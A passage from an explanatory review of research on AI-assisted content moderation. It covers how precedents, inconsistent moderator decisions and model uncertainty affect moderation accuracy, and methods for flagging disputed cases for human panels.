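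Scoring models against the researchers' answers makes high scores easier to reach, because the researchers, like the models, worked from a written policy and saw each post without the surrounding thread or moderators' private knowledge. The score of 0.60 therefore measures how well Gemini applied a policy as the researchers understood it. It does not show that Gemini would predict Bluesky's decisions better than Bluesky's own service, which matches its own decisions by definition.

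The models did best with examples that were typical of each kind of violation. When Majumdar and colleagues instead chose the labelled posts most similar to the one under review, the models did much worse because they flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This seems to contradict Mazzoni and Failla's results with similar cases, which included a test of Jev on the same Bluesky posts, with the images replaced by descriptions. In that test, five similar examples raised Jev's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79.

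The difference may come from which decisions the examples contained. Majumdar and colleagues picked similar posts only from those that Bluesky had labelled, so the model saw many violations that resembled the new post but no similar posts that were acceptable. Mazzoni and Failla picked the most similar posts regardless of the decision. A model can learn what separates removed comments from approved ones by seeing similar examples of both. If it sees only the removed comments, it may treat a new comment's resemblance to them as a reason to remove it.

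The source of the labels may have mattered too. Mazzoni and Failla labelled their precedents using their own judgements and also scored the models against their own judgements. Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's decisions as examples but scored the models against their own judgements, which differed from Bluesky's on 16 per cent of the posts it had labelled.

### When past decisions are inconsistent or out of date

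Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that precedents can also teach a model a community's past mistakes. They point out that moderators can see which earlier cases the program received, but that this does not ensure that those cases were decided correctly.

A model that correctly applies a community's usual standard can still lose points when moderators apply it inconsistently, as probably happened in *SLM-Mod*. Users of r/changemyview award a "delta" to someone who changes their view, and the rules forbid misusing it. The fine-tuned models removed several short comments about deltas that moderators had left up. These removals counted as errors, but moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were probably right and the moderators had missed the comments.

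Occasional mistakes in past decisions matter less if a model sees several precedents. Suppose five past cases raise the same question as a new comment, and each recorded decision independently has a 70 per cent chance of matching what most of the team would decide. A model that copies one precedent will agree with the team's majority 70 per cent of the time, while a model that follows the majority of the five will agree with it 84 per cent of the time. If the benchmark's correct answers are equally unreliable, however, the two models will score 58 and 63 per cent, so most of the improvement will not show up in the scores.

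Mistakes that moderators or their bots make repeatedly do not cancel out in this way. For example, moderators rarely reversed removals made by the filter for "idiot" in the logs behind *The Gray Area*. If a model received five of these removals as precedents, all five would support removing even a harmless joke. Precedents drawn from a log would therefore be more trustworthy if they excluded removals that no person had reviewed.

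Similar wording can also mislead. An embedding model rates "your argument is stupid" and "you are stupid" as close in meaning, but a community may allow attacks on arguments while forbidding attacks on people. Mazzoni and Failla compare this to legal precedent, where the hard part is deciding which similarities between two cases matter to the decision.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to address this with a system for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. One program condenses each post into its main claim, its topic, its type of expression and the phrases most likely to matter for the decision. Another finds the 16 most similar past cases in a library of 40,000. The system then chooses the most common decision among the cases that are similar enough to the post. If none are, the post goes to a person. No language model reads the policy when the system makes a decision.

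They tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. Its average recall across the levels was 84 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a fine-tuned language model. They then simulated a policy change that altered the correct answer for a fifth of the posts. After they updated the decisions in the library, the system's recall was still 83 per cent. Recall fell from 65 to 54 per cent for a language model that was still given examples with the old decisions. Outdated decisions can thus lower recall considerably, but correcting them is quicker than training a new model.

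The precedents in this test were far more consistent than the decisions in a Reddit log. Twenty expert moderators labelled the posts according to a set policy, in five rounds. In each round, a random tenth of the labels went through a second, blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95 per cent. This removed much of the disagreement before the system received any precedents. Lu and colleagues also warn that a library full of nearly identical cases can amplify labelling errors, because the same mistake then counts as many votes.

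A disputed case is especially hard to use as a precedent because it contains opposite decisions. Storing only the final action would make the matter look settled, even if the team was divided and the last moderator was in the minority. Storing both decisions would preserve the disagreement but give the model no clear example to follow. The moderators' reasons could be more useful than either, since they might explain that a comment was restored because a filter had wrongly flagged a word, or because the team had agreed to tolerate that kind of joke. However, most comments in the logs behind *The Gray Area* had no usable reason.

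## Whether software can recognise a disputed case in advance

Even if a model cannot resolve disputed cases, it may be able to flag likely ones so that several moderators look at them. Researchers have tried to identify these cases by predicting how each moderator would vote and looking for a split, or by looking for uncertainty in a model's own answers, such as a probability near one half.

### Predicting each moderator's vote

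A moderation log records who made each decision but usually has only one decision per case, so a program cannot learn from it directly which comments divide a team. Koshy and colleagues trained a version of BERT for Venire, their panel voting system for Reddit, on each comment and a code for the person who judged it. The program learns how each person tends to decide, then predicts how every member of the team would judge a new comment.

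It uses these predictions to calculate the share of the team likely to favour removal and a disagreement score, which is the chance that two randomly chosen members would decide differently. If the predicted share is 60 per cent, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48.

The first test used 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. About 30 per cent of the comments split the raters three to two. Without knowing who the raters were, the program predicted whether a comment would split them this way with 70 per cent accuracy, about the same as always predicting that it wouldn't. It was somewhat better than chance at ranking divisive comments above others, with an AUROC of 0.69 (guessing would give 0.5).

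Koshy and colleagues then simulated a moderation team in which one randomly chosen rater made the first decision on each comment. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers measured how often the result matched the majority of all five raters. The best method sent a comment to a panel when the first decision differed most from the predicted majority. When it sent just over 30 per cent of comments to panels, the results matched the majority nearly as often as when every comment went to a panel.

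Choosing the comments with the highest disagreement scores for panel review did little to improve consistency. If five raters split four to one, a single rater gives the majority's answer 80 per cent of the time, and a panel of three drawn from them always does. If they split three to two, a panel raises the figure only from 60 to 70 per cent. A panel therefore helps most when few colleagues would share the first moderator's decision, and less when the team is almost evenly divided.

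The second test was closer to real moderation. Paid online workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to comments from that community. Each of the 3,280 training comments had a decision from only one person, as most comments in a moderation log do. The 200 test comments had ten decisions each. This time, about 60 per cent of comments had to go to a panel for decisions to be nearly as consistent as if every comment had gone to one. Koshy and colleagues did not establish how much of the difference from the first test came from having single decisions, less data or a different task.

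The workers also guessed whether at least five of six other people would agree about a comment, and earned ten cents for each correct guess. They and the program were each right 62 per cent of the time. But the published precision and recall imply that about 39 per cent of the cases lacked this level of agreement, so always predicting agreement would have been right about 61 per cent of the time. Disputes over this rule seem hard for anyone to foresee, so the program did not have to be very accurate to match the workers.

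### How moderators used the predictions

Koshy and colleagues retrained the program on real decisions from r/ChangeMyView's log. Six moderators then acted as newcomers to that community for about 20 minutes each, describing their reasoning as they worked. All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered starting one when the prediction contradicted their own decision, but only two considered it when the prediction indicated that the team would be divided. Their approach resembled the method that had worked best in the simulation.

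Four moderators also treated a matching prediction as a reason not to start a panel, usually to save their colleagues work. Several thought the system would help new moderators learn unwritten norms. One said it would let them act on everything in the queue, since they could vote on cases where they had only a weak opinion.

Three of the six moderators said the predictions did not change their view of a comment. One moderator said that if they were unsure and the model was fairly certain, they would probably follow it. If many moderators did this, the log would gradually fill with the model's predictions, and retraining on it would make the team look more united than it was.

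Real logs are also flawed as training data because moderators choose their own cases. A moderator who handles only flagrant insults will have removed nearly everything they reviewed, so the program may wrongly predict that they would remove borderline comments too. Koshy and colleagues warn that their tests could not detect this error, because a log contains no decisions on the cases a moderator skipped.

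### Confidence and human disagreement

Software can measure a model's uncertainty without records of individual moderators, but the model's confidence may have little to do with whether people agree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. If a model predicts the majority's answer with 100 per cent confidence, it counts as correct by the usual standard, but its confidence gives no sign that 40 per cent of people disagree.

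Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking a model what proportion of people would choose a label worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. On items that strongly divided people, models trained to reason through problems with a single correct answer did worse than ordinary models. The researchers read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reasoning models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

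Small models fine-tuned on how people's votes had split did better than the large models on most of the datasets. To train such a model, a community would first have to collect several votes on each of thousands of comments.

Adding past decisions to the prompt may not help a model recognise disputed cases. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave two models a pair of worked examples for each of three tasks. The models became more accurate, but on average their stated confidence moved slightly further from the actual split among annotators. Fine-tuning on majority labels tended to push predictions towards 0 or 100 per cent, even where annotators disagreed.

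A training method that also used how the annotators' votes split did better. For offensive language, the correlation between Qwen-3 8B's predictions and the annotators' votes was 0.75 with this method and 0.63 with fine-tuning on majority labels alone. However, this correlation also rises when a model gets more majority labels right, so it does not measure only how well the model recognises disagreement.

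### Disagreement between prompted agents

Disagreement between models may also be a warning sign. Nakamura and colleagues found that it was much higher on texts that divided people. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, produced disagreement within a single model by instructing it to act as five "agents", each with a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

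An embedding model then measured how similar the five justifications were. If at least four agents made the same decision, the system counted them as agreeing. This gave four groups:

| | Similar justifications | Different justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree | 41 comments | 197 comments |
| Agents disagree | 127 comments | 635 comments |

Wawer and Chudziak focus on the 127 comments where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They suggest that the agents understood these comments alike but weighed the competing values differently. One of these comments says that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. The agents for harm and community norms would remove it, while those for free expression and law would keep it. But Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the disagreement could also come from not knowing who "these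 people" are.

The test used 1,000 items from a public collection of hate-speech judgements. The goal was to find the quarter on which human annotators disagreed most.

| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Consistency of one agent's repeated answers | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Split in the five agents' votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
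| Difference between justifications | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| The four groups | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 items with human labels | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The four groups did better than every signal that needed no training on human disagreement, and about as well as the trained classifier. Flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.40, so the improvement over that rule is moderate. The result was similar with two other models but disappeared when all five agents had identical instructions, so it depended on the agents having different priorities.

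The agents disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 items, far too many to send to people. If the system flagged only the 127 with similar justifications, an F1 of 0.59 would mean that about 111 of them were among the 250 most divisive items. Few of the flags would be wrong, but the system would miss more than half of those 250.

### Disagreement and costly mistakes

People can disagree about a comment even when an automatic decision on it would do little harm. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav studied the difference between disagreement and harm using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. A commercial System One program answered whether each comment was toxic, along with several narrower questions about insults, threats and so on.

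The program's uncertainty on the general question did not help identify the quarter of comments that most divided the raters, with an AUROC of 0.46. For example, it gave a 96 per cent probability of toxicity to a sarcastic comment thanking someone for showing their "lack of a functioning brain", but only 59 per cent of raters called it toxic. Its average uncertainty across six narrower questions identified the disputed comments much better, with an AUROC of 0.75.

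This method did not always work. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, identified divisive comments better from its general answer than from the narrower ones, even though it was trained on Civil Comments. On the hate-speech collection that Wawer and Chudziak also used, the narrower questions gave the System One program an AUROC of only 0.52. Yadav attributes the low score to the questions, which covered kinds of toxicity rather than whatever makes people disagree about hate speech.

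To compare disagreement with the risk of a costly mistake, Yadav assigned a cost of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing an acceptable one and 0.5 to asking a person. The expected cost of leaving a comment up is 5 times the share of raters who call it toxic, and the expected cost of removing it is 1 times the share who don't. Here is how this works for four invented comments:

| Raters who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of asking a person |
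|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Raters disagree most about the third comment, but asking a person about it brings no benefit, because removing it automatically has the same expected loss. Asking is worthwhile for the second comment, although 85 per cent of raters agree that it is acceptable, because leaving it up risks a serious mistake and removing it would probably be wrong. Asking helps most when about 17 per cent of raters find a comment unacceptable, because leaving it up and removing it then have the same expected loss.

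Yadav calls disagreement and decision risk "nearly orthogonal", or almost unrelated. That is too strong for this cost formula, since both are low when raters are nearly unanimous. They move in opposite directions only between about 17 and 50 per cent, where disagreement rises while the cost of the best automatic action falls. Yadav deliberately included extra comments from the contested middle, so the conflict is more prominent than it would be in ordinary traffic.

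Uncertainty on the general question, which had failed to find disagreement, was the better guide to which comments to send to people to reduce costs. Uncertainty on the narrower questions, which had been better at finding disagreement, was hardly better than choosing at random. But the general question succeeded partly by luck. The program overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a comment a 50 per cent chance of being toxic, only about 24 per cent of raters called it toxic. That is fairly close to the 17 per cent at which human review saves most. Correcting the probabilities and then choosing comments near 17 per cent worked equally well.

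The ranking also depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If wrongly leaving a comment up were as bad as wrongly removing it, the most disputed comments would be most worth checking. In Yadav's tests, the narrower questions did better only when a missed toxic comment was counted as twice as bad as a wrongful removal, the lowest ratio tested. A community that cares about open debate might choose a ratio near that.

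The formula treats a person's decision as final, which is reasonable for catching a likely mistake. But when a comment divides a team in half, one moderator's decision is close to a coin toss, and only several votes can show that the team is divided.

### What extra review costs volunteers

Alipour and colleagues propose sending ambiguous cases to several moderators, or to more experienced ones, instead of expecting better models to resolve them. Koshy and colleagues' simulations suggest that panels would make decisions more consistent but take a lot of work. Each panel needs at least one extra vote, and a second if the first two moderators disagree. Using panels for 30 per cent of cases would add 30 to 60 votes per 100 cases, and using them for 60 per cent would add 60 to 120.

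If most cases were clear, fewer would need a panel, but a larger share of the program's flags would be false alarms. In the r/ChangeMyView test, the program predicted disagreement on 46 per cent of the divisive comments and, according to the published figures, on about 28 per cent of the others. If only 10 of every 100 cases in a queue would divide the team, a program with the same error rates would flag about 30 cases, of which only four or five would be divisive.

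Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators before building the system. Six thought predictions could reveal disagreements that would otherwise go unnoticed, and five raised concerns about workload. One moderator, who had a full-time job and a child, said building consensus was not always worth the effort. Another pointed out that if a decision took three days, the post would no longer matter. A third suggested using panels for appeals, so that a moderator could act immediately and the team could reverse the decision later.

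Better coordination might free some of the time needed for deliberate double reviews by preventing accidental ones. In simulations of Reddit's queue, *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) found that moderators spent most of their working time on reports that a colleague was already handling. Some moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey refresh the queue more often or start from the opposite end to avoid this. Panels could also reduce later work if they led a team to clarify a rule.

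Sending a case to one senior moderator takes fewer votes than a panel, but it could add to the load of people who already do much of the work, and it would not show whether the rest of the team agreed. The evidence that senior moderators decide better is weak, since those who reversed a colleague in the logs were on average only slightly more senior.

Most disputes in those logs consist of a person correcting a bot, so they need no panel. Venire's best method could be adapted to find them by treating the bot's removal as the first decision and comparing it with what the team would probably decide. One moderator could then check the removals that looked most doubtful. None of these studies tried this.

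None of these studies tested whether a program could predict the disputes recorded in a moderation log. They measured disagreement among annotators and paid workers rather than moderators. Even a test on logged disputes would count some correct warnings as false alarms, because many undisputed cases had only one reviewer. Researchers could avoid this by asking a second moderator to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision.
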